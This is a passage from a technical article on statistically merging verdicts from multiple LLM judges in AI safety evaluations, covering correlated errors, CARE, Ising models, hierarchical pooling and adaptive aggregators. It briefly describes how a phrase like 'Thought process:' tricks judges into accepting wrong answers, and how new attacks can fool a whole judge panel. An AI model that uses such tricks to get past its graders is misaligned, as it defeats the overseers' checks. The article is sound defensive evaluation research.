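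Unequal noise makes the weights more extreme. Suppose two judges have noise variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The noisier judge's score mostly reflects the shared error, so the formula subtracts part of it, which lowers the variance from 1 (for the better judge alone) to 0.8. But if the evaluator has overestimated the correlation and its true value is 0.2, the same weights give a variance of 1.87, worse than the simple average's 1.45. Nine judges have 36 correlations to estimate, so such errors are likely with a small calibration set. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using one average correlation for all pairs and not allowing negative weights.

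### Kohli's test of reweighting

Kohli tested several ways of combining the verdicts of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were mainly language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. Each of these three datasets had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as the truth. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers.

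To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli simulated votes that kept each judge's error rates but made the errors independent. For the language-inference tasks, the simulation used separate error rates for items with different levels of human agreement.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
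| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by inverse correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent voting | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The effective number of judges was between 1.99 and 2.48 on all four datasets. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0%, barely above the best judge's 71.8%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent voting. Inverse-correlation weights, which resemble the full-covariance formula, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Kohli attributes this instability to overfitting.

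Agreement among the judges was much weaker evidence of a correct label than it looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label for 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges rose only to 2.67. Safety judges can also be unanimously wrong, as the audit of contested attack responses showed.

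Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

The table doesn't support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires human labels, but so does accuracy weighting. Accuracy weighting achieved so little partly because it hardly changes the weights. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy are almost equal. The experiment is better evidence against mild reweighting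 than against relying heavily on a clearly superior judge.

The effective number of judges also depends on the panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 on 1,133 RewardBench pairs, which makes them worth 3.51 independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were worth 1.99 on the same benchmark. Across 68 subsets of at least five judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't explain the shared errors. Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation for their own panel rather than use a published figure.

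Shared errors also affect the margin of error on a reported rate. If ten judges grade 100 responses, they produce 1,000 verdicts, but a confidence interval for the attack success rate should use a sample size of 100, the number of responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares the two calculations and finds that counting every verdict separately makes the evidence look more certain than it is.

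### How shared errors can look like accuracy

Without human labels, shared errors can distort a weighted merge more than a simple average. Label-free methods rely on agreement between judges, so two judges that make the same mistakes can appear to be the most accurate on the panel.

Suppose judges G, H and K all have slopes of 1 and noise variances of 1, and the true scores also have variance 1. G and H have an error correlation of 0.8, while K's errors are independent. The covariance between G and H is 1.8, and the other two covariances are 1. The three-judge formula for estimating noise from agreement then gives

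estimated noise variance of G = 2 − (1.8 × 1) / 1 = 0.2

estimated noise variance of K = 2 − (1 × 1) / 1.8 = 1.44

The three judges are in fact equally accurate, but an evaluator who trusted these estimates would give K less than 4% of the weight, when the best weight is 47%. The merged score would have a noise variance of 0.84, compared with 0.51 for the simple average. Collecting more responses wouldn't help, because the covariances in this example are already exact.

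### How CARE separates quality from other influences

*CARE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to solve this problem by modelling the shared errors directly. It separates a hidden quality factor from one or more confounders, which are shared influences, such as length, that aren't part of quality. In a safety evaluation, "quality" would be the true harmfulness of the response.

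The version for graded scores, CARE-SVD, works as follows:

1. Calculate the covariances between the judges' scores and invert the resulting matrix. An entry of the inverse is zero if two judges have no connection beyond what the other judges' scores explain.
2. Split the inverse into S − L. The matrix S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and its remaining entries represent direct links between particular judges, for example two versions of the same model. The matrix L is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns across the judges generate all of it. These patterns represent the hidden factors.
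3. Decide which pattern in L is quality.
4. Merge the scores with weights taken from that pattern.

In step 3, the crucial one, CARE-SVD chooses the strongest pattern, assuming that quality causes more of the variation that judges share than any confounder does. If that assumption is doubtful, the researchers suggest choosing the pattern that best matches a small set of human ratings, or one that affects most competent judges to a similar degree.

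Four of the six rating datasets used to test the rule had more than one usable factor, and the strongest factor gave the most accurate merged scores on all four. But in a simulation where a confounder dominated the judges' scores, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. Contested responses to attacks are a likely place for this to happen, because judges with slopes near zero share very little variation that comes from harm.

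The theory behind CARE-SVD also assumes that the factors affect the judges in unrelated patterns. If every judge's score rises with harm, a confounder can meet this condition exactly only if it raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. If all the judges favor long answers equally, the condition fails completely, because each score contains the same sum of harm and length, and no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two. CARE can tolerate small departures from the assumption and has an optional adjustment for larger ones, but neither helps with an error common to the whole panel.

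CARE-Tensor is the version for cases where the truth is yes or no, such as whether a response is harmful. With one yes/no confounder, there are four kinds of response: harmful or harmless, each with or without the confounder. The method sorts the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them and calculates how the groups' scores vary together. Under the model's assumptions, this is enough to estimate the judges' average scores for each kind of response. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response is harmful. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate in the simulation with a dominant confounder, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of judges and used some labelled items to identify the harmful states.

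### CARE on toxicity and safety data

The researchers compared CARE with other methods on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, CivilComments and PKU-SAFER, concern safety. CivilComments contains online comments, which the judges rated for toxicity from 0 to 9, with 4.5 as the cut-off. PKU-SAFER contains pairs of chatbot responses with a human label for the safer one. PKU-BETTER is similar, but its labels show which response is better overall.

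| Accuracy | CivilComments | PKU-SAFER | PKU-BETTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Simple average | 0.690 | 0.717 | 0.726 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.551 |
| MACE | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| CARE-SVD | 0.778 | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| CARE-Tensor | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.779 |

MACE, an older crowdsourcing method designed to detect raters who guess, was the most accurate method on PKU-SAFER, slightly ahead of CARE-Tensor. CARE-SVD was less accurate than the simple average on PKU-SAFER but 8.8 percentage points more accurate on CivilComments.

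On CivilComments, calling every comment harmless might have been more accurate than any method in the table. Only about 8% of comments in the full dataset count as toxic at the cut-off the researchers used (at least half of the human raters), so if their random sample was similar, this approach would have been about 92% accurate. The judges probably flagged far too many comments, and much of CARE's gain could come from raising fewer false alarms. Moving the average's cut-off above 4.5 might have achieved the same thing, but the paper doesn't test this.

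Dawid-Skene did little better than chance on PKU-SAFER, possibly because the judges made the same errors. The researchers mention that their judges were biased towards positive scores, which meant preferring the second response. If many judges chose the second response on the same difficult pairs, Dawid-Skene could have treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy and given them more weight. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it can't fully explain the result, because MACE also ignores correlations and did well. MACE may have treated judges that usually chose the second response as guessers.

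The wording of the prompt may explain why CARE gained so little on PKU-SAFER. Under the paper's only comparison prompt, judges choose the response that helps the user more overall, with safety as one of five considerations. A judge could follow this prompt and still choose the less safe response. On PKU-BETTER, where the labels match the prompt's criterion, CARE-Tensor beat the average by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 on PKU-SAFER. The wording doesn't explain Dawid-Skene's failure, which was just as bad on PKU-BETTER.

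The researchers also used labelled data to choose CARE's settings, setting aside 15% of each dataset for this purpose. For the 5,000 comments from CivilComments, that is 750 labelled items, which would be plenty for correcting the panel's offset directly. CARE's headline 26.8% reduction in error, on the UltraFeedback ratings, is relative to majority voting, and the reduction relative to the simple average on that dataset was 9%.

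The researchers also tested attacks on the judges. They submitted wrong answers that contained little more than a phrase such as "Thought process:", which can trick a judge into marking an answer correct. Majority voting accepted 67% of the answers with this phrase, and CARE-Tensor accepted none. But every answer in the test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The result would be more useful if it included how many correct answers CARE-Tensor accepted.

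### A model for correlated yes/no verdicts

Treating yes/no verdicts as independent when judges share errors can count the same evidence twice. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of harmful responses and flag 20% of harmless ones, and half of all responses are harmful. Two judges flag a response and the third doesn't. If their errors are independent, the response is harmful with probability 0.8. But if the two judges that flagged it are copies of each other, their flags provide only as much evidence as one, which the third verdict cancels, so the probability is 0.5.

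*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* handles the cases in between with a model that physicists use for magnets. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j flags the response and 0 otherwise. For each true label, the model sets

log-probability of the verdicts = constant + sum of hⱼvⱼ + sum over pairs of Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ

The number hⱼ controls how readily judge j flags responses with that label. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to flag the same responses and negative if they tend to flag different ones.

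If the couplings between judges are the same for harmful and harmless responses, they cancel when Bayes' rule compares the two labels. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but with different weights than if the judges were independent. If the couplings depend on the label, the best rule must also account for which judges agree with each other. For example, two judges might both wrongly flag refusals that mention weapons but judge harmful responses independently. A flag from both is then weaker evidence of harm than one would calculate from their separate error rates.

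The researchers give an example where three judges vote 0, 1 and 1. Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.968 that the true label is 1, while the correct model gives 0.038, even though both use the correct error rates for each judge. The example is rather artificial, since two of the three judges are wrong most of the time. The researchers also prove that adding judges doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In one of their models, every judge is better than chance, but most of the panel is wrong together on a fixed share of items. The rule that assumes independence keeps getting those items wrong however large the panel is, while the correct rule's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows.

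They then fitted the model to the verdicts of six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. The fitting procedure is similar to Dawid-Skene's and uses no human labels.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings depend on label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
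| Toxicity of a comment | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Correctness of a summary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The toxicity result is more informative than CARE's because the 4,000 comments were split equally among four levels of human-rated toxicity, so always giving the same answer would have been right only about half the time. The test was also fairly hard, since for half of the comments, between a quarter and three quarters of the human raters had said "toxic".

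However, the researchers tuned the model's settings by hand "for best performance", which probably favours the more flexible models. They also didn't compare the results with the best single judge or with an average of graded scores. The full model needs a lot of data. With six judges it has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for Dawid-Skene, and the toxicity experiment used 3,000 comments to fit them. An evaluation with a few hundred responses, most of them harmless, would give poor estimates of the couplings for harmful ones.

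### The judges' common view and the human one

Combining scores in a way that removes all the differences between judges leaves the view they share, which may differ from people's. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far the judges' shared view was from people's. Three people and five LLM judges rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The rubric for task quality had verifiable criteria, while those for linguistic acceptability and hallucinations were more subjective.

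On linguistic acceptability, the judges' ratings correlated with each other at 0.36 on average, the same as people's ratings did. But the average correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.21. An evaluator who looked only at agreement within the panel would have concluded that the judges were as good as people. On task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

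The researchers also tested the effect of averaging by comparing each judge, each average of several judges and one held-out person with the mean rating of the other two people. They report the results as angles, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. The table gives these as correlations.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of two judges | Average of five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
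| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Averaging the judges' scores helped on every rubric. Two judges were enough to match a person on task quality, but five weren't enough on the two subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that averaging moves the score towards the judges' shared view, and that no number of such judges would match a person on the subjective rubrics.

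The second part of this conclusion depends on their assumption that each extra judge adds about 0.6 times as much as the one before. The variance formula for correlated judges implies a slower decline, with the remaining independent noise shrinking in proportion to one over the number of judges. Extrapolating their figures with this formula gives limits of about 0.44 for linguistic acceptability and 0.47 for hallucinations, slightly better than one person. So a very large panel might barely match one person, and further judges would add almost nothing.

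Weighting the judges' scores didn't overcome this limit either. The best combination of scores, which the researchers found using human ratings, explained 45% of the variation in human ratings on task quality, about 20% on the subjective rubrics and almost none in a separate set of health advice. None of these rubrics measures harm, but many safety questions, such as whether medical advice is responsible, resemble the subjective rubrics more than the verifiable one.

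### Why Kohli and CARE disagree

Kohli found little to gain from reweighting, while *CARE* reports large gains. Kohli argues that methods like CARE would also gain little, because judges from the same family are only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. This doesn't follow, since a confounder such as length can affect judges from every family. Kohli also didn't run CARE, so the two papers can only be compared through their separate experiments.

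| | Kohli | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Language inference and one set of answer comparisons | Toxicity, answer comparisons and ratings |
| Judges | Nine, mostly large and similar in accuracy | 11 to 20, all small |
| Use of human labels | To set some of the weights | To choose CARE's settings |
| Baselines | Majority vote, best single judge, simulated independent voting | Majority vote, simple average, other label-free methods |

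The two papers measure success differently. Kohli reports how much of the gap to independent voting each method closes, and no real panel is likely to close most of it. CARE reports gains over simple ways of combining scores but does not compare its method with the best single judge, which clearly beat the majority vote on three of Kohli's four datasets. CARE's method could therefore do better than averaging but worse than one good judge.

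The choice of judges probably matters too. A panel of small models is likely to include some very poor judges, so a method that can identify and ignore them can produce larger gains. This can't be the full explanation, because the Ising model also produced large gains, and three of its six judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Llama 4 models) were in Kohli's panel.

Differences between the tasks may explain more. A toxicity verdict depends on the judge's cut-off, and a whole panel can set it in the wrong place. A flexible model with well-chosen settings can correct the cut-off, which raises accuracy even if the model doesn't separate harm from confounders any better. Language inference offers less scope for such a gain. Neither the CARE nor the Ising experiments included a simple average with its cut-off fitted to the same labelled data. Without that comparison, their gains on toxicity are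 weak evidence that an evaluator needs to model shared errors to combine scores well.

Changing which judges are on the panel may help more than changing their weights. For example, the simple average of three judges with noise variances of 1 and correlations of 0.391 has a variance of 0.59. Replacing one of them with a judge that has 50% more noise variance but independent errors lowers the variance to 0.48. The evaluator needs labelled responses to find such a judge, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at about 200 to 300 items, although a safety evaluation would need more if few of its responses are harmful.

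## Letting offset and noise depend on the content

The formulas so far give each judge a single offset, slope and noise variance for everything it grades. The audits of safety judges found large differences between harm categories, attacks and responding models, so a correction that is right on average can be wrong for a particular kind of response.

### When one correction does harm

Suppose a judge scores responses about violence 1 point too high and financial advice 1 point too low. If 90% of the calibration set is about violence, the judge's average error on that set is

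0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

Subtracting 0.8 from all the judge's scores cuts the error on violence from +1 to +0.2, but worsens the error on financial advice from −1 to −1.8.

Whether this helps overall depends on the mix of responses in the evaluation. The squared error was 1 in both categories and is now 0.04 for violence and 3.24 for financial advice. If the evaluation has the same mix as the calibration set, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.36. If more than 30% of the responses are financial advice, it rises above 1, and at an even split it is 1.64.

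Tests on random splits of a dataset don't reveal this problem, because both halves have the same mix of content. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that corrections fitted to a small number of human labels, including a plain logistic regression, beat the raw judgments on every dataset tested. That is good evidence for correcting judges when the mix stays the same, but not when it changes.

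The single correction also distorts the judge's other parameters. The leftover errors of +0.2 and −1.8 have a variance of 0.36, which the estimator treats as noise, so it gives the judge too little weight even on violence. If the responses about violence are also more harmful on average, the fitted slope is too steep, because the line attributes part of the gap between the categories to the difference in harm.

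### An offset for each judge and category

The extended model gives each judge separate parameters for each category c:

yᵢⱼ = βⱼc + αⱼcθᵢ + εᵢⱼ, where εᵢⱼ has variance σ²ⱼc

The merging formula stays the same, except that the evaluator uses each judge's values for the category of the response. The difficulty is the number of parameters, which rises from 15 to 150 for five judges and ten categories.

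Partial pooling reduces the number of labels this takes. It treats a judge's category offsets as scattered around the judge's overall offset with standard deviation τ. If the slope is 1 and a category has n labelled responses, the best estimate of its offset is

w × (offset from the category's own labels) + (1 − w) × (judge's overall offset)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

For example, a judge might have an overall offset of 0.2, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, while the labels in one category suggest an offset of −1. With 4 labels, w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so the estimated offset for that category is −0.4. With 100 labels, w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96, and the estimate is −0.95.

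Across many categories with 4 labels each, the pooled estimates have a typical error of 0.35. The typical error is 0.5 if we use only each category's 4 labels, and also 0.5 if we ignore those labels and use the judge's overall offset. With 100 labels per category, pooling makes almost no difference.

However, pooling is least accurate for the most unusual categories. If the true offset in the example is −1, the pooled estimate from 4 labels has a typical error of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the labels alone. When a few labels suggest that a category is very different from the others, the evaluator should collect more labels for it before relying on the pooled value.

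In the violence example, suppose there are 100 labels and both σ and τ are 1. The pooled offset for financial advice is then about −0.9, so the correction shrinks the error from −1 to about −0.1. The judge's overall offset is 0.04 rather than 0.8, because the model weights the two categories nearly equally even though they have different numbers of labels.

The evaluator has to estimate τ. A simple way is to take the variance of the estimated category offsets and subtract the average of σ²/n, the part due to noise. With only about five categories, this estimate is very rough and can be zero by chance, which would erase every estimated difference between categories. A full Bayesian fit avoids this by averaging over the plausible values of τ.

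The same method works for slopes, noise variances (best pooled as logarithms) and the error rates of yes/no judges. The FAR.AI audit of misuse safeguards, for example, left it unclear whether its judge really caught fewer harmful responses in some categories than in others. A standard random-effects calculation on its counts puts τ at about 6 percentage points and gives these pooled rates:

| Harm category | Harmful responses labelled | Share caught | Share caught, after pooling |
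|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 67% | 72% |
| Chemical | 42 | 81% | 79% |
| Cyber | 44 | 89% | 82% |
| Explosives | 52 | 73% | 75% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 77% | 77% |

The range shrinks from 22 points to 10. Biology still looks like the weakest category, but the evidence justifies only about half the correction that the raw figures suggest.

### Hierarchical models of graders

Statisticians call models with partial pooling hierarchical models. The UK AI Security Institute has published two papers on using them in AI evaluation. It also advises evaluators to check a grader on the specific task they are using it for.

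*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models how well AI systems perform in different domains rather than how graders err, but the statistics are the same. It recommends partial pooling for groups with fewer than 20 data points and for groups of very unequal size. Its rule of thumb is that a conventional t-test needs at least 20 to 30 data points per group.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, apply the approach to graders and provide the models in the same free software. They treat a score from 1 to 10 as a hidden continuous value divided by cut-offs. The hidden value is a sum of effects, and depending on the question, these can include:

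- the offset of each grader, pooled towards the average of its type (human or AI)
- the system that wrote the response, and any favouritism by a particular grader towards that system
- the item, and any unusual strictness by a particular grader on that item
- the length of the response.

Estimating graders' offsets is more informative than computing an agreement statistic. Krippendorff's alpha for a set of human and AI graders was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated offset. Most of what looked like severe disagreement about the responses was a difference in how high the graders scored in general, which is easy to correct.

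All their data are simulated, so the examples illustrate the method without testing it on real graders. The models also need two additions to supply everything the Bayesian estimator uses. They assume the same cut-offs and noise for all graders, so they estimate offsets but not slopes or noise variances. They also pool graders within a type but estimate each combination of grader and system, or grader and item, separately. For safety categories with few labels, the evaluator should pool those combinations too.

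Terms for particular combinations are essential here. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for correcting strict and lenient examiners, to LLM judges' ratings of summaries. The log-odds of a rating moving up one level are

quality of the summary − strictness of the judge − strictness of the dimension − threshold

In this model, a judge is equally strict on every dimension. If the dimensions were harm categories, the model couldn't describe a judge that is too harsh on violence and too lenient on financial advice.

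An offset can also depend on a measured feature, which adds only one parameter. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated the effects of length, position and shared model family on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4. One standard deviation of extra length raised the log-odds of winning by 0.16 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.27), enough to raise an even chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Sharing the judge's model family had a larger effect, 0.41, but this estimate has no interval. If GPT-4 was the only judge, we can't tell from these comparisons whether it favoured OpenAI's models or those models were better.

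The estimated effect of length has a similar weakness. A longer answer to a harmful request often contains more harmful detail, so subtracting the whole effect of length would remove part of the score that reflects real harm. With human labels, the evaluator can regress the judge's scores on both the labels and length. The length coefficient then measures only the part of the effect that the labels don't explain.

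### Noise that depends on the response

The noise variance can vary with features of the response too:

ln σ²ᵢⱼ = aⱼ + b₁ × length + b₂ × (not in English) + b₃ × (refusal wording) + b₄ × (spread over repeated runs)

To fit it, the evaluator first fits each judge's line, then regresses the logarithm of the squared residuals on the features. With normal noise, these logarithms average 1.27 below the logarithm of the variance, so the evaluator adds 1.27 to the intercept. A coefficient of 1.39 for non-English responses means the noise variance is four times as large for them, which doubles the standard deviation. Noise is hard to estimate, so unless there are hundreds of labels, it is safer to use the same coefficients for all judges.

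The effect on the merged score depends on which judges become noisier. The table uses the grades from judges D, E and F in the earlier example, where the harm threshold was 5.5.

| Noise standard deviation | Judge D's share of weight | Estimate | Stated standard deviation | Probability above 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual values | 50% | 5.99 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Doubled for judge D only | 20% | 5.98 | 0.89 | 70% |
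| Doubled for all three | 43% | 5.56 | 1.31 | 52% |

If judge D alone struggles with a language, most of its weight moves to the others. If all three struggle, their weights relative to one another stay the same, but the estimate becomes much less certain and moves towards the prior. (*AGORA* also adapts its weights to the item, but only to the item's position on the scale.)

The spread of a judge's scores over repeated runs shouldn't replace σ, because it misses errors that recur on every run. Fitting b₄ to labelled responses shows how strongly the spread predicts error.

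### Disagreement between judges

Disagreement between judges is another possible feature, and measuring it needs no extra data. Part of it comes from the judges' offsets, so the evaluator should correct the scores for these first. The remaining disagreement is still an imperfect sign of error, because judges can disagree when a response has no clear correct score and can agree when they are all wrong.

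Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish an ambiguous item from a divisive one. Suppose 60% of labellers choose "harmful" and 40% choose "harmless". All of them may have a firm view, or 20% may think the response is harmful while the other 80% find it unclear and split evenly when they have to choose. Adding an "unclear" option to the labelling form separates the two cases. But their BayesJudge model assumes that a human rater's errors don't vary with the content, so it would not fit a labeller who is strict on one category and lenient on another.

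Agreement on a wrong answer, which Kohli found in a panel of nine judges, is the more serious problem for safety. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found an average error correlation of 0.78 among six small judges. With equal noise variances σ², the scores of such a panel would differ from each other with a standard deviation of only 0.47σ, while their average would have a typical error of 0.90σ. An evaluator who calculated a standard error from the spread in the usual way would get 0.19σ, which is less than a quarter of the real error. (Mistakes in the human scores may account for some of that correlation.)

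### Methods that adapt to each response

Three published methods go further and adjust the weights, or the trust in the result, for each item. SkillAggregation dates from 2024, while JudgeMoE and SCUR (the risk score by Ba and colleagues) both date from October 2026.

| Method | Inputs | Human labels | Comparison with equal weights | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillAggregation (Sun and colleagues) | The text, and each judge's probability of "yes" | 250, for choosing settings | Accuracy higher by 4.8, 0.7 and 1.2 points with small judges, and by 3.7, 0.7 and 0.1 with large ones | None |
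| JudgeMoE (Liu and colleagues) | Each judge's probability for every possible score | Human scores for training, about 213,000 in the full training data | Rank correlation with people of 0.383, against 0.304 | None |
| SCUR (Ba and colleagues) | Each judge's verdict probabilities, where possible under altered prompts too | None | Errors among the half of verdicts rated safest: 14.7%, against 17.4% when ranked by the average probability | None |

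SkillAggregation uses a small language model, usually GPT-2, to read each item and estimate the true answer. It trains the language model jointly with two skill rates for each judge to predict the judges' verdicts. The skill rates are equivalent to the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then combines the language model's estimate with the judges' verdicts. A penalty on steep slopes stops overconfident judges from dominating.

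In the version shown in the table, the skill rates depend on the text. Sun and colleagues also tested fixed rates, which were almost as accurate. Letting the rates vary added at most 0.2 points in six tests and slightly reduced accuracy in one. Most of SkillAggregation's improvement over the majority vote came from GPT-2's own prediction. On the hallucination task, GPT-2 trained to imitate the vote was 2.6 points more accurate than the vote itself, which is over half of SkillAggregation's gain.

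This only weakly supports weights that depend on content. A model trained on the judges' verdicts also learns the errors they share, such as flagging refusals that mention bombs. The method also needs a lot of data, and with 1,000 items it did not reliably beat a majority vote.

JudgeMoE learns from human scores instead, so it can correct errors that the judges share. A small neural network turns each judge's probabilities for the possible scores into a weight for that item. Two judges may both give a response 4 out of 5, for example, but one may put nearly all its probability on 4 while the other is almost as likely to give 3 or 5. JudgeMoE uses the weights to take a geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, then calculates the expected score. The network doesn't receive the response itself, so it can detect uncertainty but can't directly recognise a topic on which a judge is confidently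 wrong.

The table covers five datasets, each graded on two scales. Its baseline, an equally weighted geometric mean, is fragile because one judge can spoil the result by giving the right score almost no probability. Fixed weights that account for correlations between the judges' errors reached 0.341, nearly half of JudgeMoE's gain. JudgeMoE's remaining lead of 0.043 has a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.085, so these tests don't establish that weights need to change from item to item. On conversations, the fixed weights did better than JudgeMoE.

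JudgeMoE also performed poorly with an unfamiliar kind of judge. Adding COMET, a specialised translation metric, to a panel of three language models reduced JudgeMoE's correlation with human ratings of translations from 0.247 to 0.162, even though COMET alone had a correlation of 0.433. On another translation test, keeping only the two best judges and retraining raised the correlation from 0.038 to 0.165. A further obstacle is that many commercial judges don't provide their probabilities. JudgeMoE reached 0.263 with only the judges' final scores as inputs.

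SCUR leaves the majority verdict alone and estimates how risky it is. It fits the model of judges' log-odds described earlier and predicts each judge's verdict on an item from the other judges' verdicts. It then measures how undecided the panel is, how far individual judges depart from their predicted verdicts, and how much altered prompts change the verdicts, for example after swapping the two answers or demanding a stricter standard. It converts each measure to a percentile z between 0 and 1 and combines them:

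risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of 0.79. One extreme value is enough to make the risk high. In one chatbot comparison, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but their verdicts were so sensitive to changes in the prompt that the risk was 0.97.

SCUR was also better than the four simpler measures at finding errors among verdicts on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, although the results on the two smallest datasets were imprecise. This makes it more useful than raw disagreement for choosing which verdicts people should check. It would still miss a shared error that persists through every prompt change. For harm grading, suitable prompt changes would be swapping the labels, as described earlier, or asking for evidence before the verdict.

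### Too many categories, and categories without labels

Finer categories leave less bias within each category, but also fewer labels. A category's own labels give a better estimate than the judge's overall offset only when the number of labels, n, is greater than σ²/τ². With σ = 1, that takes more than 4 labels if τ is 0.5 and more than 25 if τ is 0.2. Pooling makes the choice of categories matter less, but splitting a category still gains little if the judges behave almost identically on its parts.

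The verdict tables that Zhu and colleagues tested involve a similar trade-off. The tables usually did worse than simpler rules on real data. But on artificial data where the truth depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the combinations. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the simple model unless separate validation labels show a clear gain, and the same rule is sensible for adding categories.

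A new kind of attack or a new AI system has no labels at first. The pooling factor w is then zero, so the model uses each judge's overall offset and should add τ² to that judge's error variance. If the judges' deviations on the new content are independent, they partly cancel in the merged score. But a new attack may well mislead all the judges in the same direction, so the evaluator should also include an error term shared by all the judges.

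The prior should be weak, because it describes the old content. If judges D, E and F share an error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate stays at 6.16, but the 90% interval widens from 5.0–7.4 to 4.1–8.2. The probability of being above the harm threshold falls from 82% to 70%.

The evaluator can roughly estimate the shared error by leaving out each known attack in turn and measuring the error in its corrected scores. This estimate may be too low because a new attack isn't a random draw from the old ones. Attackers look for content that judges score incorrectly.

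Wider uncertainty is useful only if it changes what happens to the response. If p is the probability of harm, a response should go to a person when both of these are larger than the cost of a human review:

p × cost of a miss

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

For example, if the loss is 50 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, people should check every response whose probability of being harmful is between 4% and 80%. The response above would be labeled harmful automatically if its content were familiar, but a person would check it if it came from a new attack.

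People should also label a random sample of the new responses, including those that the judges confidently rate as harmless. Otherwise nobody will notice an attack that fools the whole panel. The first few labels reduce the error most. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the typical error in a judge's estimated offset for the new category falls from 0.5 with no labels to 0.35 with 4, 0.22 with 16 and 0.16 with 36.

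A new version of a judge also makes the old parameters unreliable. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of versions and found that strictness changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. After an update, the evaluator should rerun the judge on the existing labelled responses.

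## Testing the estimator against the average

Whether the estimator beats the average depends on how much a panel's judges differ, so an evaluation team has to test both methods on its own panel. For the test, the team needs human-labelled responses that it did not use to fit either method, and these should differ from the fitting data in the same ways that future responses will.

### Holding out whole groups

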